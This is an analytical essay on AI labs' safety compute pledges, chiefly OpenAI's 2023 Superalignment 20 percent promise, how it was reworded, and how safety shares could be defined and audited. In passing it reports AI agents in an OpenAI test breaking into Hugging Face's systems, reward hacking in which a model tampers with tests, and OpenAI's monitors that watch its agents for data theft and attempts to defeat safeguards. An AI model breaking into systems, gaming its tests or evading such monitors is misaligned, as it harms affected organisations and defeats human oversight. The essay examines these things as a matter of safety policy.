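Companies could have committed to a share in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. The passages quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) don't require any share of compute or money for safety. They require four layers of controls and audits: companies must monitor their models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of oversight. A company could follow these procedures with a safety team of almost any size.

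The accord also has no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI, as Gan points out. Its audits might push companies to put more effort into safety, but in Gan's model each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is one page long, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls its mention of future "laws or regulations" vague. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

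The accord therefore doesn't commit any of the six companies to the one-third share the scientists proposed. OpenAI's earlier pledge doesn't either, since it was for 20 percent of a fixed stock of compute. Anthropic's 6 percent was a measurement of the share of research compute it used for safety, not a promise. Reaching a third of the same total would have taken more than five times as much safety compute.

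## Wording the promise: OpenAI's 20 percent of compute

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team that would work on keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. The company called this problem superintelligence alignment and the team Superalignment. A single sentence of OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* contains the promise, which sets aside "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on the problem.

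Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, was to lead the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. They planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. A team with this plan probably needed compute more than most safety researchers do.

The number impressed people. Leike posted that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reported. Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours told podcast listeners that OpenAI would give "over 20% of their computational resources" to a project Leike was overseeing. OpenAI had almost certainly promised less than that, but how much less depends on how one reads the pledge.

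### What the sentence left open

"The compute we've secured to date" most naturally means a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. The Decoder read it that way and wrote of 20 percent of "today's secured computing power". The South China Morning Post instead wrote of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which suggests a total that includes future deliveries.

Even a fixed stock might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. OpenAI has since used "securing" loosely. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company has already passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure in the United States. (Power is a common rough measure of how much computing a data centre can do.) But *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial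 officer, puts the company's compute at only about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, so most of the 10 gigawatts was presumably still on order or under construction. If OpenAI had four times as many chips on order as running in July 2023, counting the orders would make the pledge five times larger.

The schedule is just as unclear. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, the Fortune journalist Kahn (2024) cites a source close to the team who said nobody ever explained whether the promise meant 20 percent in each of the four years or 5 percent a year. It might also have meant 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

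These schedules differ in total compute as well as timing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of chips in July 2023. If it gave alignment research 20 of them for four years, the researchers would get 80 unit-years of compute, where a unit-year is one unit running for one year. If it gave them 5 units for four years, they would get 20 unit-years, a quarter as much. If it gave them 2 units for three years and 14 in the fourth, they would also get 20 unit-years, but 70 percent of that would come in the last year. The problem is that OpenAI promised a fraction of "compute" without saying whether it meant chips or the work they do over time.

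OpenAI promised the compute for work on superintelligence alignment, but did not explicitly promise it to a particular team. The announcement calls the Superalignment team the company's "chief basic research bet" and adds that "we expect many teams to contribute". Leike drew a similar distinction in a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), where he first said the compute would go "to this effort" and then rephrased this as the effort of alignment.

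But the promise covered only part of what people call safety. In the same announcement, OpenAI described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on making products like ChatGPT safer and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. A reader in 2023 could fairly conclude that the 20 percent was for controlling future superhuman systems, that most of it would go to the new team, and that filtering ChatGPT's answers wouldn't count toward it.

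### What the team received

Kahn published the first detailed account in May 2024, ten months after the announcement. Six people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI never allocated the promised compute. The team got far less through the company's ordinary compute budget, which managers reassess every quarter. All six said the team never had close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

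Researchers at OpenAI could also ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for projects that came up between budget meetings. The sources said executives routinely rejected the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

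Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, and OpenAI's staff forced his return. Sutskever never came back to work, so the team lost the one person with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. If that is right, the shortage began while Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was still leading the team, so the boardroom fight can't have caused it.

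All the sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike spoke publicly, though he didn't mention the 20 percent. After resigning in May 2024, he posted that "sometimes we were struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions.

Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other jobs. The company said it was redistributing the team's work, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to Leike with a plan that put more weight on testing models in development and less on theoretical ways of making future models safe. The plan moved the company away from the problem for which it had promised the compute,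 though it may be a sensible research strategy.

In April 2026, a New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI #16*, gave a more precise figure. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team told the magazine that it actually got between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team added that most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

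Some of these four people may also have spoken to Kahn, so the two articles can't be counted as having ten independent sources. The New Yorker's figure is also a share of the company's total compute, which was growing, while the pledge was a share of what the company had in July 2023. If OpenAI's compute had tripled by the time it closed the team, 2 percent of the new total would be 6 percent of the old one. That would still be less than a third of the promised 20 percent, though it would be enough to meet a schedule of 5 percent a year.

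The New Yorker also reports that when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. By then, the company had already benefited from the commitment. Leike called the team "a pretty effective retention tool". The magazine estimated that the promised compute could have been worth more than a billion dollars.

### OpenAI's answer to the senators

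In July 2024, five US senators sent Altman a letter, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), that first asked whether OpenAI planned to honour its commitment to dedicate "20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety". If so, the senators wanted to know what steps the company was taking, and if not, what percentage it was actually dedicating.

This wording helped OpenAI. The senators asked for a number only if the answer was no, so the company could say yes without giving one. They also described the promise as covering AI safety in general rather than superintelligence alignment, which made it easier to keep.

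Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company had promised AI safety "at least 20 percent of the computing resources we had secured", spread over several years. He added that the commitment was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and that OpenAI continued to uphold it. In that passage, he didn't say how much compute OpenAI had given to safety.

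Altman repeated the message on social media the next day. In the post, which NDTV reproduced, he wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

| | Compute | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% of what OpenAI had secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% of what OpenAI had secured | AI safety across the company | Several years |
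| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety efforts across the company | None given |

Kwon was right that the promise was never for one team alone, since the 2023 announcement mentions many teams. But he was wrong to suggest that it had always covered safety in general, because in 2023 OpenAI described its work on current products as separate from the new effort. Under the 2024 wording, the company could count that work toward the 20 percent.

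Altman's version is also easier to misread. It leaves out the word "secured", so a reader would probably take "the computing resources" to mean all of OpenAI's compute. A news agency report on Kwon's letter, carried by NDTV, similarly described the promise as 20 percent of "its computing resources". So while OpenAI was widening what counted as safety, people were coming to believe that its promise covered far more compute than it did.

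Kwon's answer is hard to reconcile with Murati's reported remark. If she told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic, the company could hardly have been upholding it a few months later. Both statements could be true only if the two executives were talking about different promises.

### How growth shrinks a fixed fifth

Suppose a lab has 100 units of compute, promises 20 of them to safety and then triples its capacity every year. The lab can keep its promise by giving safety the same 20 units each year, but safety's share of the total falls to 6.7 percent after one year (20 of 300 units), 2.2 percent after two (20 of 900) and 0.7 percent after three (20 of 2,700).

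OpenAI's actual growth has been about this fast. Friar gives the company's capacity as 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into H100 equivalents, and growth looks even faster by that measure because newer chips do more computing per watt. The table uses capacity at the end of 2023 in place of the July 2023 figure, which OpenAI hasn't published.

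| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity in gigawatts | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Share taken by a fifth of the 2023 capacity (0.04 GW) | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Capacity in H100 equivalents | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,743,000 |
| Share taken by a fifth of the 2023 capacity (20,600 H100s) | 20% | 5.3% | 1.2% |

OpenAI probably had less compute running in July 2023 than at the end of that year, so the true shares may be even smaller, unless "secured" includes chips on order.

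The share has presumably kept falling in 2026. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling annually. If its capacity grows as fast, a fifth of the 2023 stock will be about 0.2 percent of the total when the four years end in July 2027.

A fixed amount of compute can still be valuable. Epoch AI says that a million H100s could handle dozens of simultaneous training runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023. At that rate, 20,600 H100s might be enough for roughly one such run, which is a lot for a team of a few dozen people. OpenAI also had a fair reason to promise a fixed amount, since in 2023 it couldn't know how much compute it would have by 2027.

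Safety researchers often need to study the newest models, which take more compute to run and train as they grow. Researchers with the same chips as in 2023 could therefore run fewer experiments on them. People who heard "20 percent" in 2023 also expected safety to remain a large part of OpenAI's work, but a promise of a fixed amount of compute did not guarantee that.

### Whether OpenAI kept the promise

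The answer depends on how one reads OpenAI's promise. The table gives the main readings and the compute each would have required at the end of 2025 if OpenAI had to supply it continuously.

| What OpenAI promised | H100 equivalents | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, for the Superalignment team | 20,600 | Broken |
| A fifth of the 2023 stock, for superintelligence alignment by any team | 20,600 | Uncheckable so far |
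| A fifth of the 2023 stock, for any safety work | 20,600 | Uncheckable, but easy to keep |
| A fifth of all compute, for any safety work | 349,000 | Uncheckable, and doubtful |

If the compute was for the Superalignment team, OpenAI broke its promise. The evidence comes mostly from anonymous sources, but two separate investigations reported it, and it fits Leike's public complaint. Kwon disputed who was supposed to get the compute, but in his passage on the pledge he didn't deny that the team got little of it. OpenAI couldn't have kept the promise by providing most of the compute later, because it closed the team more than three years before the deadline.

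The second reading, in which any team can use the compute for superintelligence alignment, is closest to what OpenAI wrote. Nobody outside the company can check whether it kept the promise in this sense, because the work moved to other teams in 2024 and OpenAI hasn't published how much compute they use for it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had quit that April, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of some 30 people working on the safety of human-level AI remained. That is discouraging, but it is only weak evidence about compute, since fewer researchers could still use more chips.

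The deadline hasn't passed, and OpenAI has grown so much that keeping the promise would now take a small share of its compute. Using 20,600 H100s for four years is 82,400 H100-years. If OpenAI had done nothing until July 2026, it could still supply all of this by July 2027 with just under 5 percent of its end-of-2025 capacity. On the schedule of 5 percent a year, it would need about 1.2 percent. At almost any time before the deadline, a company can therefore truthfully say that it is upholding a promise like this, whatever it has done so far.

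Under the third reading, the one in Kwon's letter, OpenAI has probably kept the promise already or will by July 2027. It would be surprising if a company of this size used less than about 1 percent of its compute on safety work of all kinds. OpenAI might also count the monitoring of its own models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors, a figure unrelated to the 20 percent in the pledge. But OpenAI hasn't published its total for safety, so this is a guess and not enough to conclude that it kept the promise.

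The fourth reading takes Altman's post literally. It would have required 349,000 H100s at the end of 2025, more than three times OpenAI's entire capacity two years earlier. Nothing public rules this out, but it seems unlikely, given that Anthropic's own figure was about 6 percent of its research compute, which is only part of its total compute.

More evidence may still come out, but the most obvious sources haven't been promising. When Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in 2026, the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC News. In its August 2026 post on pacing, OpenAI wrote that it was continuing to "invest aggressively in alignment research" but didn't say what share of compute that research gets. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (2026) noted that the company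 hadn't disclosed what share of its compute it monitors either.

Reorganisations will also make it harder to reconstruct how much compute went to safety. The Next Web reported that when OpenAI's head of safety systems left his post in 2026, an executive told employees that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development". That could well make the models safer, but it also means that more of the relevant compute will be used in projects that have other purposes. Anyone checking in July 2027 whether OpenAI kept its promise would have to decide how much of that compute to count as safety work.

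### A version that outsiders could have checked

OpenAI could have avoided most of these disputes with a longer promise. Here is one way to write it, again using the end-of-2023 estimate in place of the unpublished July figure:

> In every quarter from October 2023 to June 2027, OpenAI will use at least 45 million H100-hours for research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. This is a fifth of the compute we have running today. Work on the safety of our current products does not count. The Superalignment team will control at least half of these hours, and if we close the team, we will name its successor within 30 days. We will publish the hours within 30 days of the end of each quarter, and an outside auditor will check them and publish the result.

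The 45 million hours comes from running 20,600 H100s for the roughly 2,190 hours in a quarter. Stating the promise in hours makes clear when the compute is due, and a quarterly minimum fits the way OpenAI already budgets its compute. Weighting the hours by each chip's computing power also makes it harder to meet the target with old hardware, since an hour on a chip with a tenth of an H100's power would count as a tenth of an hour.

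This wording would have made the shortage public quickly. If the team had 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023, it was using about 2 to 5 million H100-hours a quarter, when the minimum for its half was 22.5 million. OpenAI would have had to publish that by the end of January 2024, more than three months before it closed the team. If Murati thought the commitment unrealistic, a figure in chip-hours would have given her a good reason to say so before the announcement.

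The auditor could have seen OpenAI's total chip-hours privately and published only whether the company met the minimum. This would have addressed a reasonable objection OpenAI might have raised, that publishing the totals would tell competitors how much compute it had. Friar has since released the 2023 capacity anyway. Keeping the records is feasible, at least for a company that labels its jobs as they run. Dean and Larsen propose a database that covers every workload and the GPU-hours it used, and Anthropic has started to publish how it divides its compute.

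The reworded pledge still shrinks as a share of OpenAI's total compute, because it keeps OpenAI's choice to promise a share of a fixed amount. A company that wanted its safety compute to grow with the business could add a second minimum, such as 5 percent of all the compute it acquires later. With that addition, OpenAI would have had to give safety work about 102,600 H100s by the end of 2025. That is 5.9 percent of its capacity, about five times the 1.2 percent required by its original wording, though far below the 20 percent many people thought it had promised.

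## Deciding which work counts as safety

OpenAI made its 20 percent promise easier to keep by counting safety work across the company, instead of only research on controlling superhuman AI. Both definitions of "safety" are reasonable, and a company that wants to report a high share can usually find a reasonable definition that produces one.

People disagree about which work counts as safety partly because they want different things from the promise. Some want new knowledge about how to control AI, since they think nobody has enough of it yet. Others want less harm from the models that exist now. A filter that blocks requests for help making a poison does a lot to reduce harm but adds almost nothing to what people know about controlling AI.

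### Research, testing and running costs

Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, is the easiest work to count as safety. Its purpose is to prevent harm, and the lab could often earn more in the short run by using its chips for something else. Critics object mostly when the research also makes a model easier to sell.

Testing a model before release can reveal dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, or bad behaviour such as deception. A company would count this testing as safety work because a bad result can stop a release. But it also has to test whether its models are any good, and a critic might ask how much of the testing would disappear if the company stopped caring about safety. It would probably drop a test for help with biological weapons, but it would still test coding ability.

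Misuse filters prevent harm today by blocking dangerous requests, which is a good reason to count them. The objection is that they're a cost of doing business, like a shop's security guards. A company with twice as many customers has to run about twice as much filtering, and nobody learns anything new from it. Research on a better filter should count even if the cost of running the filter doesn't.

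Companies also monitor their own AI agents, which write code and run experiments with access to internal systems. This monitoring has a better claim to count as safety spending than misuse filtering does, because it guards against people losing control of an AI, the danger that motivates most of these promises. Still, a company needs the monitoring because it chose to give work to agents. If those agents do capability research, a critic can fairly count the monitoring as a cost of that research.

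Security work is also hard to classify. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can remove its safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security and sandboxing (running a model's code in an isolated environment) among its defences against misaligned models. But software companies protect their trade secrets anyway, and Anthropic would presumably guard such valuable files even if they were harmless.

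A compute share is also a poor measure of security work. OpenAI tightened security in its research environments in the summer of 2026, after AI agents in one of its tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers' time and delayed experiments hardly show up in a share of the compute in use. If OpenAI counted chips left idle by the delays as safety compute, its share could jump, even though nobody would be using those chips for safety research.

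### OpenAI's 20 percent for monitoring

The monitoring that OpenAI described in August 2026 adds roughly 20 percent to the compute used for the inference it covers, though the increase varies a lot between workloads.

The monitoring starts with detectors that use little compute and inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a short piece of text). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute and examine the model's actions and available reasoning for signs of data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm.

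OpenAI requires this monitoring for evaluations and for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The rule applies to models that can use tools and are at least as capable as Sol, one of the company's 2026 models. Since August 7, OpenAI has also required it whenever anyone runs Astra, a stronger model, with tools.

The 20 percent is therefore a share of the monitored inference, not of OpenAI's total compute. If the example lab with 100 units of compute monitors 15 units of inference, the monitoring takes 3 units, or 3 percent of its compute. Even a lab that monitored everything else it ran would use 20 of every 120 units for monitoring, or 16.7 percent.

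Monitoring also requires continued spending, because it protects people only while it runs, and that spending rises and falls with the amount of AI activity. If the example lab doubles its monitored inference from 15 units to 30, monitoring rises from 3 units to 6. A lab that counts monitoring as safety can raise its safety share by giving more capability research to AI agents. If engineers invent a detector that catches just as much with half the resources, the safety share falls even though nobody is less safe.

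A promise about coverage would suit monitoring better than a promised share. OpenAI's rule for Astra is such a promise, since a single unmonitored run with tools would break it. Monitoring still costs money, and according to The Next Web, OpenAI won't bill customers for it. But a company that promised 20 percent of its compute for safety research wouldn't keep that promise by spending 20 percent extra on monitoring its agents.

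### Work that also makes models more capable

The hardest work to classify is training that makes a model both better behaved and more useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the classic case. People compare a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Alignment researchers helped develop the method, which later became central to making ChatGPT a product people wanted.

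A newer example is training against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its developers wanted. A coding model might tamper with the tests instead of fixing the program. OpenAI includes this work in its alignment research, with good reason, because a model that cheats its graders might also cheat the people overseeing it. But customers also want programs that work, so a company with no interest in safety would still pay for much of this training.

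Sometimes a company can't use a model until it has done more safety work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the company's existing tests had missed, so OpenAI suspended access. It then built new tests, improved the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This was safety work by any ordinary definition, but OpenAI also needed to do it to resume using a valuable model.

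In such cases, Dean and Larsen count work as capability research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This strict rule suits their aim of slowing capability research because it gives companies fewer ways to hide that research. But their category for other research allows "minimal" effects on capabilities, so the rule is a little less strict than it looks, and they admit that there are many edge cases.

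The strict rule has a serious drawback when applied to a promised minimum of safety research. A lab would get no credit for a method that made its products both safer and better, so it would have a reason to prefer research too abstract to improve any product. This drawback might be worth accepting if the spillover into capabilities is itself dangerous. The AI Futures Project assumes one unit of spillover for every five units of safety work, which would be enough to matter under a tight limit on capabilities.

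Another option is to count only the extra resources needed to make the model safe. If a training run would take 3 units of compute without honesty training and takes 4 with it, the lab would count 1 unit as safety. This seems fairer than counting all 4 or none, but the lab has to estimate the compute for a run it never did, and it has an incentive to estimate low because that increases the amount it can count as safety.

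### Safetywashing

Critics call it safetywashing when a company presents ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for signs of this in the tests researchers use to measure safety. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They combined each model's scores into one capability score using principal component analysis, a method for finding the main pattern in many measurements. That score captured about three quarters of the variation in the test scores.

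The researchers next calculated how closely the ranking of models on each safety test matched their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. For a popular test of truthfulness, the correlation was around 0.8. So a company could raise its truthfulness score by training a larger model, then announce a safety improvement without having done any safety research.

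The correlation with capability depended heavily on the measure. Two of the measures test calibration, or whether a model is right about as often as its stated confidence implies. The Brier score, which also rewards correct answers, had a correlation above 0.9, while the other, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.2. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally more dangerous.

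Given these correlations, a rising safety score is weak evidence of safety research unless it rises by more than the model's capability would predict. Work on truthfulness may still be worthwhile, since a more truthful model may well be safer. The study compared test scores, not budgets, so it doesn't measure how much compute companies mislabel.

Later experience suggests that capability can also bring new dangers that older tests miss. OpenAI found that its long-running model's persistence helped it solve hard open problems but also gave it more opportunities for unwanted actions. The 2024 study mostly used tests in which models answer questions, so its correlations may not hold for agents that work for hours. OpenAI's experience is only one case, but it is a good reason to count research on how agents fail as safety work, even when that research also makes them more useful.

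Dean and Larsen regard misclassified capability work as one of the main threats to accurate compute reports, and warn that it can happen without explicit deception. If researchers can get chips more easily for "robustness" than for "performance", for instance, more of them will describe their projects as robustness. US auditors found something similar in public research when they checked which nanotechnology projects were really about safety.

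### Anthropic's 6 percent

Anthropic published its measurement of safety compute on September 17, 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. The company also published how much of its research is done by AI and how well people oversee its agents. Anthropic chose to track compute because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026).

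EconoTimes reports that AI-driven research and development took about 12 percent of research compute in the July week when safety work took about 6 percent. The two categories may overlap, since AI can also do safety research.

Because the safety share is so small, errors in the best-effort labels behind the 6 percent figure could change it considerably. If 2 percent of the work not labelled as safety was really about safety, the true share would be 7.9 percent. If instead a quarter of the work labelled as safety was mainly about capabilities, the true share would be 4.5 percent.

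The denominator excludes compute that serves customers, so the compute used to run misuse filters on customers' conversations is presumably outside the 6 percent. The figure also covers only a single week, which isn't enough to show what is normal. That week came before Amodei's essay, so the figure can't show whether the company changed its priorities afterwards.

Anthropic cautions that safety research needs relatively little compute. It also expects its numbers to change if AI companies coordinate on slowing down, and it has suggested reserving compute for safety as one possible way to pace AI development.

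The estimate is still more useful than most of what AI companies have published about safety spending, because it states the period it covers and the total that safety is a share of. Its main weakness is how it decides which work counts as safety. Even if some people disagreed with those labels, a second measurement using them would show whether safety's share was rising or falling.

### Counting people

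Staff shares are easier to understand than compute shares, and companies made promises about safety staff long before the current AI boom. In 2017 Facebook, now Meta, promised to double the number of people working on "safety and security" from 10,000 to 20,000 by the end of 2018. It passed that target and reported about 30,000 people. Roughly half of them reviewed posts, and many were contractors.

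By 2021 Facebook had 40,000 people working on safety and security. Many of them weren't among the company's roughly 68,000 employees, so dividing the first number by the second, which gives 59 percent, overstates the share of employees who worked on safety. The company expected to spend more than $5 billion on safety and security that year, about 4 percent of its revenue. Neither the headcount nor the spending is a good measure of research, because so much of the work was moderating what users posted.

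AI labs' safety teams have been far smaller. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so the 25 or so people left on its Superalignment team at the end were roughly 3 percent of the staff. That excludes everyone who worked on the safety of existing products. Comparable recent headcounts for the main labs are scarce, and a safety team's headcount falls if a lab moves its members into the teams that build its models, even if they keep doing the same work.

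Headcounts also leave out the work that AI does. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work.

METR, an outside group, has found signs that help from AI makes a large difference. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and interviews with staff. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believe much of the speedup comes from AI. Outsiders can't retrace the estimate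 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Suppose 30 of a lab's 100 researchers work on safety, so safety's share of staff is 30 percent. Now suppose the lab's AI agents do as much work as another 200 researchers, and the lab assigns only 20 researchers' worth of that work to safety. Safety then gets 50 of 300 researchers' worth of effort, or 16.7 percent, even though its share of staff is still 30 percent.

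A staff share can also understate a lab's safety work, because it leaves out work done by models. OpenAI expects models to drive most of its security work soon, and Anthropic's risk report includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment. A lab that promises a staff share should therefore also promise a share of its research compute. Otherwise it could meet the staff target while giving nearly all its AI agents to capability research.

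### One lab with three safety shares

The example lab uses 55 of its 100 units of compute for research. The table divides 12.5 of those 55 units among six kinds of work, using invented amounts. The other 42.5 units count as capability research under any definition.

| Work | Units | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research with no expected gain in capability | 1.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
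| Alignment research that also improves models | 1.8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety testing before release | 1.5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring the lab's own agents | 3 | No | No | Yes |
| Security testing and isolation | 0.5 | No | No | Yes |
| Training for both good behaviour and usefulness | 4 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total counted as safety** | | **1.7** | **5** | **12.5** |
| **Share of research compute** | | **3.1%** | **9.1%** | **22.7%** |

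The three columns apply different definitions to the same work on the lab's chips, and each definition has a sensible purpose. Someone worried that safety research speeds up AI would choose the narrow one. The middle one covers research and testing whose main aim is safety, and the broad one covers everything in the research budget that reduces harm.

If the lab has promised 20 percent of its research compute to safety, it must devote 11 units to it. It already exceeds that by 1.5 units under the broad definition, but falls 9.3 units short under the narrow one. A company could therefore make the promise and use the broad definition to claim success without changing its work.

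Counting misuse filters as safety work could raise the share further. If the filters use 2 of the 45 units that serve customers, the lab would have to add those 2 units to both the numerator and the denominator. The broad share would then be 14.5 of 57 units, or 25.4 percent.

For a promise about safety research, the middle definition is the best of the three. It counts useful research that also improves models, and it excludes monitoring costs that rise automatically as the lab uses more agents. Its weakness is that a lab could relabel capability research to fit the second row. Publishing the amount for each kind of work would let readers apply their own definition. For example, a reader who accepts everything in the broad column except the dual-purpose training could subtract those 4 units and get 15.5 percent.

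## Checking a company's reported share

Publishing how much compute goes to each kind of safety work only helps readers if the amounts are right. Dean and Larsen have proposed a way to prove that a company has cut its capability research, and an auditor could use the records it relies on to check a promised safety share. They released the plan quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of it.

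### From a log of jobs to a published figure

The company first builds a database of every job its chips run. Each entry records the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the time and who started the job. Entries for research jobs also link to the code and data. Entries for inference jobs record the model and whether the output later went into training. Because AI agents now start many research jobs themselves, the database also links each job to the agent that launched it, so an auditor could trace a chain of jobs back to its start.

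The company then converts its different chips into one unit, such as the H100. Suppose a lab gives safety researchers 10,000 hours on old chips and capability researchers 10,000 hours on chips five times as powerful. Safety gets half of the hours but only a sixth of the compute. If the lab rates the new chips as three times as powerful instead of five, safety's share rises to a quarter. Both ratings could be defensible because a chip's advantage varies with the task. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish their conversion ratios. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier warn that ambiguities like this create loopholes in laws that depend on compute, and they propose common accounting standards to close them.

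Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers sort the jobs by whether they advance capabilities, and the company estimates how much of its compute sat idle. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, in a report that also explains the method, estimates the error rate and lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. The report also describes about 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be chosen.

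That sample is a useful safeguard against mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled category went to capability research, 30 random picks would include at least one mislabelled project about 96 percent of the time. If only a fiftieth did, one report would include such a project about 45 percent of the time, but a year of reports would almost certainly include several. Readers would still have to recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

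The last step is verification by a third party. Lifland divides this into checking that the compute the auditor can see matches the reported split, and checking that the company isn't also using compute the auditor can't see. For the first check, an auditor can pick entries from the log and read the code. The second requires an inventory of every chip the company owns or rents.

Physical measurements may eventually help check a company's reported share. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the electric current a GPU draws and fitted a detector to the pattern of permitted work. The detector flagged nearly all the prohibited training in the test, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, it needs a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. The method also can't verify a safety share by itself, because training a model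 to be honest presumably draws much the same current as training it to write code.

### Reading an example disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate their procedure with an invented company:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use fed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

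The 2 percent is compute that served customers, but the company then trained its models on the output. Dean and Larsen count it towards capabilities, which brings that total to 66 percent.

The 4 percent for other research is the closest thing here to safety research. It is 5.9 percent of research compute (4 ÷ 68), or 5.7 percent if the 2 percent of customer use counts as research too. Adding the safeguard classifiers brings the total to 8 percent of all compute, or 8.6 percent of the compute in use. A company could truthfully use any of these as its headline figure, but a reader with the whole table could calculate the others.

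The table still isn't quite enough to check a safety promise, because "Other research" leaves out safety work that also makes models more useful and could include harmless research unrelated to safety. An auditor would need one more column in the log, recording whether each job meets the company's announced definition of safety.

Dean and Larsen also show the same company after it has moved compute out of capability research. Customers now get 51 percent of its compute, the classifiers 11 percent, other research 11 percent and capability research 19 percent. Other research gets 36.7 percent of research compute (11 ÷ 30), slightly more than the one third that scientists asked for in 2023.

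### How much error a promise can bear

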